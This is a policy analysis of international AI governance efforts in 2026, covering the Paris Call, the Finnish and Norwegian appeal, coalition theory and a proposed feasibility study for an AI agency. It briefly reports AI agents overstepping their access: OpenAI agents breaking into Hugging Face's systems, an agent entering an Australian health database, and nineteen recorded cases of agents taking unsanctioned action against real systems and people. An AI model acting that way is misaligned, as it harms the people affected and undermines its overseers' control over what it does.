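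Spielkamp is right that an agency would take years to create. Even with the United States pushing hard, the IAEA took almost four. But governments can enforce existing laws while they study an agency, and the two tasks mostly need different people. His plan also depends on the American authorities, and the US president had just promised to protect the industry from safety measures.

### The text of the Paris Call

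President Emmanuel Macron of France met political leaders and company executives by video on 9 November. Signatories of the resulting Paris Call agreed that AI needs clear and predictable regulation, rigorous evaluation standards, and quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists three further commitments they made: a common framework for evaluating advanced models, responsibility and accountability for everyone involved in AI, and information sharing with early warnings.

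The framework for evaluation has the most practical detail. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, signatories want a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people can compare one company's model with another's. The evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control. A standard format would be an improvement, because companies now describe risks in their own ways, which makes comparison difficult for outsiders. But the repository would hold only non-sensitive information, and the results that worry governments most are likely to be sensitive.

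Accounts differ on what companies promised about shutting down models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that they committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), citing the French presidency, describes a narrower promise to provide ways to interrupt a model, which a company could keep without ever interrupting one.

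Governments also accepted the task of creating the legal frameworks the signatories want, which would give companies "certainty" and protect citizens "in case of large-scale damages". The promise of certainty may help explain why so many companies signed, since they can plan more easily around predictable rules than around a different law in each country.

As far as published accounts show, the text has nothing comparable to the institution in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. It states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is true and does not rule out a new agency, but it points towards cooperation among existing organisations.

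### Six governments, ten companies and the guests

The Canadian prime minister's office published the list of first signatories, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces. Six heads of state or government signed, from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems four months earlier. Four civil society organisations also signed: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

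Global News names Japan among the first governments to endorse the text, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did take part in the meeting. She supported closer technical exchange on risk assessment and said states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which sounds more like a reservation than an endorsement. Libnanews reports seven participating companies instead of ten. Perhaps only seven joined the meeting and the other three just signed.

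Several guests who were not on the first list also attended, including Britain's prime minister, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and representatives of Sierra Leone and the UN, according to AWP's *KI-Risiken*. Bessent's presence is a small sign that the Trump administration is willing to discuss AI risks in a group that does not propose a global regulator. American companies went further than their government by signing, though Google and Meta did not sign. No Chinese company or official is on the list.

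The list grew within two weeks, but the totals again differ. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers shortly before the UN summit on 23 November. In a video message to the summit, Macron cited 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Two leaders from one country might account for the extra politician, as with Finland in September, or another state and another company may have joined between the two counts.

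### The missing enforcement

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the Paris Call has "no teeth", though he had nothing against its content. The call is voluntary, no regulator will follow up on it, and he thinks voluntary standards in the AI industry have already failed. The French presidency announced no timetable and no penalties.

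He is right that a company can break its word without legal consequences. The Paris Call could still have some effect if the repository appears, because journalists and customers could then see which companies had left their entries blank. This pressure is weak compared with a fine and would not affect companies that never signed, but it takes little effort and works across borders.

Macron suggested stronger pressure at the November summit, saying that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted governments to buy AI products only if they can switch them off, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

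Both ideas rely on the customers in states that have no leading developers. Barbados is too small to impose terms alone. The European Union is large enough, but France would need the support of other members because the EU sets most rules for its common market. A coalition could pool its purchasing in the same way. But conditions on market access only affect companies that want to sell there. A company could lose control of a model in its own data centre before offering it to anyone, and the damage could still reach the countries with the strictest conditions.

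### How the two appeals fit together

Five of the six governments on the first Paris list, all except France, had already signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. The new signatories in November were therefore mainly France and the companies. This overlap makes it unlikely that the two appeals are rivals, and it means that adding their totals counts several governments twice.

Each appeal has something a study committee would need. Finland and Norway brought together states from several regions around the question of an institution, but they have no leverage over the developers. Macron brought in three of the most important American AI companies without asking them to support an agency. A committee drawn from those states could ask the companies for evidence on how they test their models, what outside evaluators would need to see, and how quickly they could report an incident. The companies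 have already promised to disclose their models' capabilities and risks, so they would find it awkward to refuse entirely.

They might still become more cautious if the committee's report could lead to inspections. Their signatures on a voluntary text are poor evidence that they would accept binding rules from an international agency. The same applies to governments. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are the most obvious countries to approach about a study because they have joined both appeals, but none is known to have offered staff or money.

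### The Bridgetown summit

The next chance to act on the appeals came on 23 November, when Guterres and Mottley hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Before the meeting, HeadTopics reported that the organisers expected ministers from Finland and Norway, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military AI off the agenda.

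At the end Guterres asked member states to develop, within the next year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. This is the closest the autumn's diplomacy has come to setting a deadline. The request came from Guterres rather than the signatories of either appeal, and his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

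The framework is also a different project from the institution that Guterres had welcomed in September. It would bring together safety tests, standards and incident reports, but Gill described it as a structure within which countries build their own safety systems. He said it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres wanted national approaches to be compatible. Governments could agree on such a framework without discussing an agency. They could also find, as they worked on it, that somebody has to maintain the standards and collect the reports, which would raise the question of an institution again.

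Poorer countries have reason to want help with this, since low-income countries have six teams that respond to computer security incidents and high-income countries have about 500, according to figures Gill cited. Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity and hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung reports that the hosts' final declaration named no donors and that there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

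### Britain's G20 presidency in 2027

Britain was not among the first signatories of either appeal, but it will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Macron's meeting that he wanted AI at the forefront of its discussions that year. Libnanews, citing Downing Street, reports that he also offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. His government wants to advance international standards and encourage uses of AI such as new treatments for cancer and dementia. The published plans do not mention an agency or a study of one.

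The G20 has an advantage over both appeals because the United States and China are members. So are the European Union and several countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian text in September: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. But the G20 has no permanent secretariat and works by consensus, so the United States could keep any mention of a UN agency out of G20 declarations. Shared methods for testing models or a common form for reporting incidents would be more realistic goals, since American officials have said they still want to exchange best practices.

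Finland and Norway are not G20 members in their own right. If Stubb and Støre want the group to discuss an institution, they will have to persuade Burnham or another G20 leader to raise it. A finished study would give that leader something more specific to propose than a one-page appeal.

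## What decides whether a coalition of willing states succeeds

Coalitions of willing states have started with between eight and about sixty members, and the number of founders is a poor predictor of how they turned out. Times in the table run from the governments' first public call or meeting to the adoption of their text (for the Safety Report, to its first full edition).

| Case | What blocked consensus | States at the start | Leading states missing | Time to adoption | Outcome | Later joiners |
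|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Soviet demand for a ban on using nuclear weapons | 8 | Soviet Union | 34 months | Agency since 1957 | Soviet Union and India during the talks, China in 1984 |
| Mine ban | Consensus rule in the weapons talks | 50 | United States, Russia, China | 11 months | Treaty since 1999 | 166 parties at the peak; five have left |
| Cluster munitions ban | Consensus rule in the weapons talks | 46 | United States, Russia, China | 18 months | Treaty since 2010 | Over 110 parties; one has left |
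| IRENA | Repeated deadlock on renewables at the UN | 53 to 60 | United States, Russia, China, Brazil (at the signing) | 6 months | Agency since 2010 | 170 members by 2026 |
| UN Environment Organization | Opposition from five large countries | 46 | United States, Russia, China, India, Brazil | Never | Abandoned in 2012 | African governments |
| Global Partnership on AI | American objections in the G7 | 14 and the EU | China, Russia | 24 months | Merged with OECD work in 2024 | 44 countries after the merger |
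| International AI Safety Report | Nobody sought UN consensus | 30 | Russia | 15 months | Two full reports | None; the United States withdrew |
| WAICO | Nobody sought UN consensus | 29 | United States, all G7 and EU states | 12 months | Treaty signed | 7 within weeks |
| September 2026 appeal | American rejection of global oversight | 20 | All permanent members of the Security Council | Same day | No study by late November | 12 |

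The French campaign for an environment organisation began with as many states as the campaign to ban cluster munitions, but it needed its opponents' agreement. The founders of the treaties and of IRENA could proceed without that agreement, and they worked on problems where a state gains a good deal from its own effort.

These cases probably make coalitions look more successful than they are, because groups that never produce a treaty or an agency leave few records. The renewables coalition of 2002, for instance, now gets only a brief mention in histories of IRENA.

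### Why a fifth state stays out

Coalitions have much more trouble when every state benefits from the efforts of a few, since each then has a reason to leave the work to others. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how far voluntary agreements can overcome this problem. Because no outside authority can make states keep a treaty, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members keep to it because leaving would make them worse off.

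Economists consider a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies these two conditions to disease control.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work. Twenty identical states face a common danger, and each can pay 10 to reduce it. Each payment is worth 3 to every state, including the one that pays, so it produces total benefits of 60. But a state that pays alone loses 7, so no state pays.

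Now some of the states form a coalition and agree to pay only if doing so leaves each of them better off than if nobody paid. With *k* members, each member gains 3*k* − 10 and each outsider gains 3*k*.

| Members that pay | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 50 | (no outsiders) |

Three members would each lose 1 by contributing, so they do nothing. Four is the smallest number that makes contributing worthwhile. If one of the four left, the other three would stop contributing and the payoff to the state that left would fall from 2 to 0, so all four stay.

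A fifth state would gain 5 by joining but already gains 12 as an outsider, so it does not join. Any larger coalition loses members for the same reason until four remain. The twenty states then gain 200 in total, a fifth of the 1,000 they would gain if all of them paid.

The coalition gets smaller as the gains from cooperation grow. If each payment were worth 6 to every state instead of 3, two members would be enough to start, and a third would prefer to stay out, although full cooperation would give each state 110. If each payment were worth only 0.6, the coalition would need 17 members, but full cooperation would give each state just 2. Barrett reached the same result with more realistic models, in which treaties attract fewer members when there is more to gain.

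Real treaties are larger than this. According to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the average environmental agreement has 25 countries, and more than three-quarters have over five. Many of these agreements require little of their members, which fits the theory. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, for example, 35 countries committed to cutting emissions by an average of only 5 per cent from 1990 levels.

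The theory is also limited because economists derived the small coalitions from particular formulas for costs and benefits, as Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*. With other formulas, a large coalition can be stable even when the gains are large. The example is therefore a good guide to why states stay out, but real coalitions won't necessarily have exactly four members.

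A treaty also depends on whether members stay and comply after they join. The paper *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes the incentive to join with a serious commitment from the incentives to stay and to comply. The mine ban attracted many members over 25 years, then lost five when Russia's war made staying riskier.

### Starting small, and penalties for outsiders

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, recommends starting with the states that want the most cooperation, letting them agree on demanding terms, and admitting others as they become ready to accept those terms. If all states negotiate together, the reluctant ones weaken the terms. An agreement that starts small grows more slowly but ends up deeper than one that included every state from the start.

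Their argument holds only if states differ in how much they want cooperation, or if some change their views. In the example above, all states are identical, so four members could wait forever for a fifth. But if the first four developed a method that cut each payment from 10 to 2, every other state would pay out of self-interest, because it would get 3 back. Cheap and trusted ways to test AI models or verify how a data centre is used could have a similar effect, so a small group has good reason to work on them early.

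In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger remedy for climate policy, a club whose members put tariffs on goods from countries outside it. In his models, coalitions without penalties achieved very little, while even small tariffs could sustain a large coalition. In the example, joining costs a state 7, since it pays 10 and gets 3 back. Any penalty above 7 on outsiders makes joining the better choice however many others join, so all twenty states join, each gains 50, and nobody pays the penalty.

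The Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer began with 24 countries in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. *Earth stewardship* attributes its success partly to the threat of restricting trade with countries outside it. But the founders also included the main producers of the gases, companies were already developing substitutes, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. A coalition on AI would start without most of these advantages.

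### A study is cheap, control is not

Free-riding is no obstacle to a feasibility study, because a study is cheap enough for one interested government to fund. Germany's environment ministry paid for the options study that preceded IRENA, and Britain pays for the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. Five states with good lawyers and engineers could probably do the work as well as fifty, though fewer governments would trust the result. The main drawback of joining is diplomatic, since the United States might resent it.

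Controlling frontier models is in one respect harder than the problem in the example, where every state's payment is worth the same. With AI, most of the danger comes from the few countries whose companies build the most capable systems. If only the United States and China can reduce the danger, the other eighteen states can each pay 10 and gain nothing. An agreement that includes one of the two countries is better than none, because fewer companies would be taking risks. But that country would fear losing its lead to the other and would be tempted to leave.

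How Washington and Beijing see the danger matters a great deal. According to lecture slides on Barrett's later work, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), states struggle to enforce agreements but coordinate fairly easily. If both governments believed that an uncontrolled system would ruin them, each would want to hold back as long as the other did, and they would mainly need a way to check that the other was holding back. If either believed that winning the race was worth the risk, it would want to cheat. A study could help with the checking, but it is much less likely to change what either government wants.

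Some researchers therefore propose almost the reverse of a Committee of the Willing, starting with the two leading powers. In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members of its executive council. The paper proposes adding other states with power or specific leverage over AI, while limiting the number of parties so that the council can react quickly.

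The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that an agreement to do so could work without every country. It says a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter the rest. This is plausible if the holdout has a small AI industry, but it does not help a coalition without the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and run the largest clouds.

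### The leverage of states without leading developers

States outside the two AI powers can use their markets, their place in the supply chain, their ability to test models, and public disapproval to try to influence those powers. Research from 2025 and 2026 on these "middle powers" gives little reason to think any of the four would be enough today.

Many of these states have not yet used their power to regulate AI at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated. It would be awkward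 for these governments to ask an international agency for requirements they have not imposed on companies themselves.

It is disputed whether countries gain much influence over AI models by controlling access to their markets. Schwab and colleagues describe one view, that AI companies can satisfy strict countries cheaply by selling the same model everywhere and changing only the documents that come with it. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that building a different one for each market would be too expensive. Both views could be right about different rules, since a company can meet a demand for a risk report with paperwork but has to change the model to make it refuse to help with biological weapons.

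Countries also depend on AI companies. In June 2026 an American export directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). A country whose hospitals and ministries rely on such models has little leverage when it threatens to shut them out.

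Supply chains look more promising, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this by interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials about their talks from 2022 to 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling some of its older machines to China. The Dutch eventually agreed, although these sales were valuable to ASML.

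The former American officials had held back from applying US export rules to ASML mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of them named Dutch retaliation as a reason. The United States could have applied the rules at any time, an option one official called a "pistol on the table", because ASML's machines depend on American parts and software. Even the light source for the most advanced model comes from San Diego.

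Dylan concludes that a middle power needs an asset the leading power cannot replace, must suffer less than the leading power if it withholds that asset, and must be able to survive retaliation. The Netherlands met only the first condition. The evidence comes from participants' recollections of one negotiation, in which the Dutch never made a threat, but it is better than the common assumption that a monopoly gives its owner power over everyone who needs the product. The Dutch case also weakens the comparison between the Netherlands today and Belgium in 1954, because Belgium's uranium, unlike the Dutch asset, did not depend on American parts.

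Several suppliers acting together would be harder to punish. Brookings lists what the United States needs from Europe, Japan and South Korea, including optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. A project outline from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) is even more hopeful about this leverage and describes ASML's machines as a possible "weapon". But Brookings advises against using the leverage to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It warns that the United States could respond even to a careful joint effort with conditions on chip licences, stricter cloud contracts, semiconductor tariffs or pressure through security ties.

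A bill in the US Congress could cut companies like ASML off from American components and customers if they ignore limits on trade with China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* (2026). In a draft letter to 35 governments, obtained by Reuters and described by Brookings, the State Department also called membership of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target is China's WAICO, but the draft does not name China, so American officials could use the same words against a Committee of the Willing. It is unclear whether they ever sent the letter.

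This leads some analysts to recommend working with a leading power instead of around it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls alignment with either the United States or China the most coherent path for many countries. The research organisation Forethought thinks American allies can bargain because the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. A study committee taking this approach would ask Washington for something modest, such as prompt incident reports, in return for cooperation on chips, but doing so would tie the committee to one side.

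Testing AI systems gives middle powers a less visible kind of influence. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases during ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Findings like these reach other governments and the press, and companies value a trusted outside check. But the institutes mostly test what companies let them test, and almost none of the evaluation bodies in the study can act on what they find.

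Stigma is probably the weakest of the four for now. It made landmines embarrassing for the United States, which could manage without most of them. Leading AI models, by contrast, are popular and profitable, and much of the risky work happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot see it. A serious accident could change public opinion quickly, but a coalition cannot plan on one.

### Two coalitions with the leading powers inside

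The Financial Action Task Force is the best example of a small group that changed how non-members behave. The G7 created it in Paris in 1989 to fight money laundering. It had 16 members, no treaty and no UN mandate, and it published forty recommendations within a year. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies.

Much of the pressure on countries to cooperate came from publicity and the response of banks. In 2000 and 2001 the Task Force named 23 places that did not cooperate, and banks in member countries began to treat customers from those places with more suspicion. By 2006 all 23 had changed enough to leave the list. The Task Force now has a "grey list" for countries with serious gaps. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on it reduces the money flowing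 into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average.

The Financial Action Task Force works like Nordhaus's club, but it uses access to the banking system instead of tariffs to put pressure on outsiders. It works because the countries that host the financial centers of New York, London, Frankfurt and Tokyo were members from the start. In 2005 the Security Council urged all states to follow the Task Force's standards, so the group also gained UN support without first asking for a mandate.

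The Proliferation Security Initiative began in a similar way. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had no legal ground to keep the cargo. President George W. Bush announced the initiative the following May, and eleven states agreed by September on principles for intercepting shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. It has no treaty, secretariat or budget. More than 100 states have endorsed it, including Russia in 2004, but China has stayed out.

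The Proliferation Security Initiative's results are hard to judge because states keep most interceptions secret. American officials credited it with stopping a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003, though others involved said that operation was separate. The initiative did help the United States get agreements that made it easier to board ships registered in Panama, Liberia and other countries with large merchant fleets, but these agreements matter only because the United States has a navy that can use them.

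Advocates of a Committee of the Willing can fairly cite both groups as evidence that informal coalitions move fast and can win UN support afterwards. But the United States belonged to both and supplied much of the pressure. The AI equivalent of being cut off from banks would be losing access to advanced chips, cloud computing or leading models, and a coalition without the United States could not make that threat.

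### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two states that could do most to control frontier AI, have opened their own talks. President Trump and President Xi agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, citing China's account, reports that at their Washington summit in September they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned further talks for November.

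The United States and China have not fully agreed on what to call the subject. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

That November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue should let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and that he expected the two to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had also mentioned uncontrollable AI agents, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, as possible subjects, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Advocates of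 an AGI agency worry about similar dangers.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would need laws or rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents before the planned US-China channel can function. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

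The November meeting in Shenzhen supports his caution. Trump and Xi both spoke in favour of cooperation, but the Chinese account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Days earlier the United States had further restricted China's access to AI technology, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China was threatening countermeasures. Because the dialogue depends so much on the two leaders getting along, the next dispute over chips could end it.

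The talks between the two powers could nonetheless become a rival to the committee. The United States can now point to them when others call for a global institution, and governments that don't want to annoy either power can use them to justify waiting. If the two powers did agree on limits, they would be unlikely to let thirty other states rewrite those limits.

But a channel between two governments leaves out everyone else who might be harmed. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. Nothing published about the channel suggests that a third country in Australia's position would be warned. Other states have good reason to study how they could get such warnings. A shared definition of a serious incident would also be useful to the two powers.

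China has left room for this. Its spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the UN should have a central role, Yeni Şafak reports. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a precedent. After the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, other states in the negotiations won changes, including the article on nuclear disarmament, partly because they had already thought about what they wanted. A finished study would put today's middle powers in a similar position if Washington and Beijing ever bring them a text.

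### Legitimacy, exclusion and rival forums

Critics of such coalitions object that volunteers appoint themselves and then present other states with a nearly finished design. Burma and India made this complaint in the 1950s, and the name "Committee of the Willing" is likely to invite it again. Supporters can reply that a study binds nobody and that any state may ignore it, which is convincing for a report but much less so for an agency with powers over other states. The Financial Action Task Force is open to the same objection because it judges 200 jurisdictions by rules that 16 members first wrote. Small countries resented its lists while the United States tolerated anonymous shell companies. In 2016 the Task Force's own assessors rated American rules on company ownership non-compliant, but the United States never appeared on a list.

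Poorer states have a more specific complaint, that they are left out of the negotiations. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, but none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, according to Schwab and colleagues. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final. Coalitions can easily repeat this, because the governments with money and spare diplomats volunteer first.

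Even in a universal forum, a country can have a seat but be unable to afford the experts it needs to use it, which was Zambia's concern about the second Global Dialogue. A small committee could pay for its poorer members to take part from the first draft. The committee would benefit too, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found.

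The danger of rival blocs is harder to dismiss now that China has WAICO and the United States has Pax Silica. In theory, two coalitions are also harder to keep together than one, because members must want neither to leave their coalition nor to switch to the other. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* counts eight conditions for two stable coalitions and three for a single one. The same article finds that, with many states, Barrett's pessimistic result still applies when there are two agreements, so splitting into blocs does not solve the free-riding problem.

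Overlapping membership is the best available way to keep a third group from becoming a third camp. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, for example, signed both the WAICO treaty and the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. This works only while the leading powers tolerate it. If the United States sends its letter and enforces it, Kazakhstan will have to choose a side, and a committee that includes both sides will be much harder to assemble.

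The UN's supporters are likely to object that this is forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever body has the most convenient rules or members. If states that dislike the Global Dialogue's pace leave for a smaller group, the Dialogue loses some of its most active members and may become even slower. Companies could also pick the weakest of several competing standards. But the mine ban would not exist if Canada had waited for the consensus talks, which continued anyway. The objection is strongest against a permanent organisation that does the same work as the UN panel and competes with it for experts. A temporary committee on a question outside the panel's mandate would take little away from the panel, though it might strain the smallest delegations, which often have one diplomat to cover every meeting on technology.

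## How willing states could run the feasibility study

A temporary committee would need a mandate, members, money and a closing date. Neither Glenn nor the governments behind the September 2026 appeal are known to have published a plan for any of these, so this section describes one possible design. Some of its rules come from proposals for other bodies. The seat numbers, dates and budget are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. On these assumptions, ten states could steer a one-year study costing $6 million, and the largest contributor would pay less than $2 million.

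### The question and the members

Glenn's slide refers to a UN "AI/AGI Agency", and the appeal asks UN members to explore creating an institution. Both wordings favour creating a new body. A more neutral mandate would have the committee compare a new organisation with leaving the work to existing bodies or giving one of them more powers. Governments should write the mandate themselves, because the Millennium Project has campaigned for an agency for years. Four or five governments from different regions could agree on a one-page mandate and give other states a month to comment. They could start on their own, without a General Assembly mandate, since winning one might take as long as the study.

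In the mine and cluster munition talks, only states that endorsed a ban could negotiate as full participants. A feasibility study should not copy this rule, because it needs people who expect an agency to fail and can explain why. A state could join by accepting the mandate, naming an official and an expert, and paying its share, whether or not it supports an agency. The September appeal remains open to leaders of other countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland, and the committee could also stay open to new members until drafting begins.

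The 20 countries that first signed the appeal would make a regionally unbalanced committee. The UN sorts its members into five regional groups for elections. Eleven of the 20 belong to the Western European and Others group, four to the Asia-Pacific group, three to the Eastern European group and two to the African group. None is Latin American. A steering group with two seats for each region would be formally balanced, but the organisers would first have to recruit two Latin American governments. Costa Rica, which helped lead the talks on the UN's scientific panel, is an obvious candidate.

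Equal seats would also mean that Germany pays almost a third of the cost for at most one seat in ten. German officials might accept that for a study, which binds nobody, but they would be much less likely to accept it for an agency.

### Host, experts and votes

The UN secretariat would be the most legitimate host, but it is short of money. IISD reports that the UN's 2026 budget abolished 2,900 staff positions and that members owed $1.586 billion in December 2025. Singapore may be a better choice. It signed the appeal, has an AI safety institute, and has reasonably good relations with both the United States and China. Whoever hosts the staff should not also choose the chair.

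*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) contains useful rules for the study's experts. It recommends a council of 40 member states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts, who would write the report and have no current ties to industry or government. A state that disagreed could add a footnote, but changing the text would require the support of two-thirds of the council. The General Assembly chose a structure for the panel that has no council of states.

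Their voting rule suits a feasibility study rather well. In a steering group of ten, seven states would have to agree before they could overrule the experts, so one government could not hold up publication. The rule still gives governments more control than they have over the International AI Safety Report, where the chair decides, and they would probably insist on that extra control for a text about powers and budgets.

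The committee would need former nuclear inspectors, treaty lawyers, budget officials and chip engineers as well as AI researchers. Morse and colleagues would exclude current employees of governments or companies but allow former ones. That exception matters here because nearly everyone with inspection experience gained it in public service.

### Evidence from companies

The committee could not compel a company to answer. It could ask for information that companies can give without revealing how their models work:

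- What access do outside evaluators need to find a dangerous ability, and how long does the work take?
- How soon after a serious incident could the company notify a foreign government?
- Which of these disclosures would American or Chinese law forbid?

The companies that signed the Paris Call are the natural ones to ask first. Each could submit a public answer and a confidential one, which the secretariat would keep from member governments. The final report would list the companies that did not reply.

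Morse and colleagues wanted an industry council, with both large developers and smaller firms, to meet at least three times a year because they expected companies to share more when the exchange is regular. That is plausible, but regular meetings may not persuade a company that fears inspections to share more. The committee should also avoid competing with the UN panel for the same people. António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel when he welcomed the appeal, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The committee and the panel could at least agree on a shared questionnaire.

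### A timetable for 2027

The diplomatic calendar suggests when to bring in states outside the committee.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Founding states adopt the mandate and appoint the experts |
| May 2027 | The committee takes its questions and a survey of existing bodies to the Global Dialogue in New York |
| September 2027 | All 193 UN members receive the draft and have eight weeks to comment |
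| December 2027 | The committee publishes the report, the dissents and its replies to comments |
| June 2028 | The experts publish one update and the committee closes |

The United States and China would receive the draft in September whether or not they had joined. Before then, their engineers could take part in technical meetings without their governments endorsing anything, as Soviet experts did in Geneva in 1955. After December, any member could ask the Secretary-General to circulate the report as a UN document.

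Twelve months is a tight but plausible schedule for the study. The UN's advisory body on AI took about a year to produce its report, and the first full Safety Report took fifteen months.

### Which functions an agency would have

The experts would have to begin by defining the agency's functions, because "AI agency" can mean many kinds of institution. *International AI Institutions*, by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos (2023), sorts earlier proposals into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating national policies, enforcing standards, responding to emergencies, carrying out joint research, and distributing benefits and access.

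*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) narrows the choice to four institutions. A commission would assess the evidence on risks and opportunities. A governance organisation would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership of governments and companies would develop advanced AI and widen access to it. A safety project would give safety researchers the computing power and model access they need.

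There is a good argument for keeping some of these functions apart, because an organisation that spreads a technology has a reason to play down its dangers. The IAEA has both promoted and inspected nuclear energy since 1957, so the combination can last, but the committee should examine whether it would be wise for AI.

In *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, Bullock (2025) went much further and examined a scenario in which the world has built a single AGI and a Global AGI Agency largely controls it, with support from the UN, the engineering association IEEE, and a coalition of governments and companies. He thought the benefits could be large but listed ten challenges, including centralised power and resistance from the private sector. A study in 2027 could set this model aside quickly, because no leading developer has offered to hand over its work.

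The committee would then compare each function with what existing bodies already do.

| Function | Who already does some of it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Research assessment | UN scientific panel, International AI Safety Report | A right to see companies' unpublished tests |
| Standards | OECD, European Union, the standards bodies ISO and IEC | Common rules for frontier models in the United States, China and Europe |
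| Certification | No international body | A check on whether governments supervise their developers |
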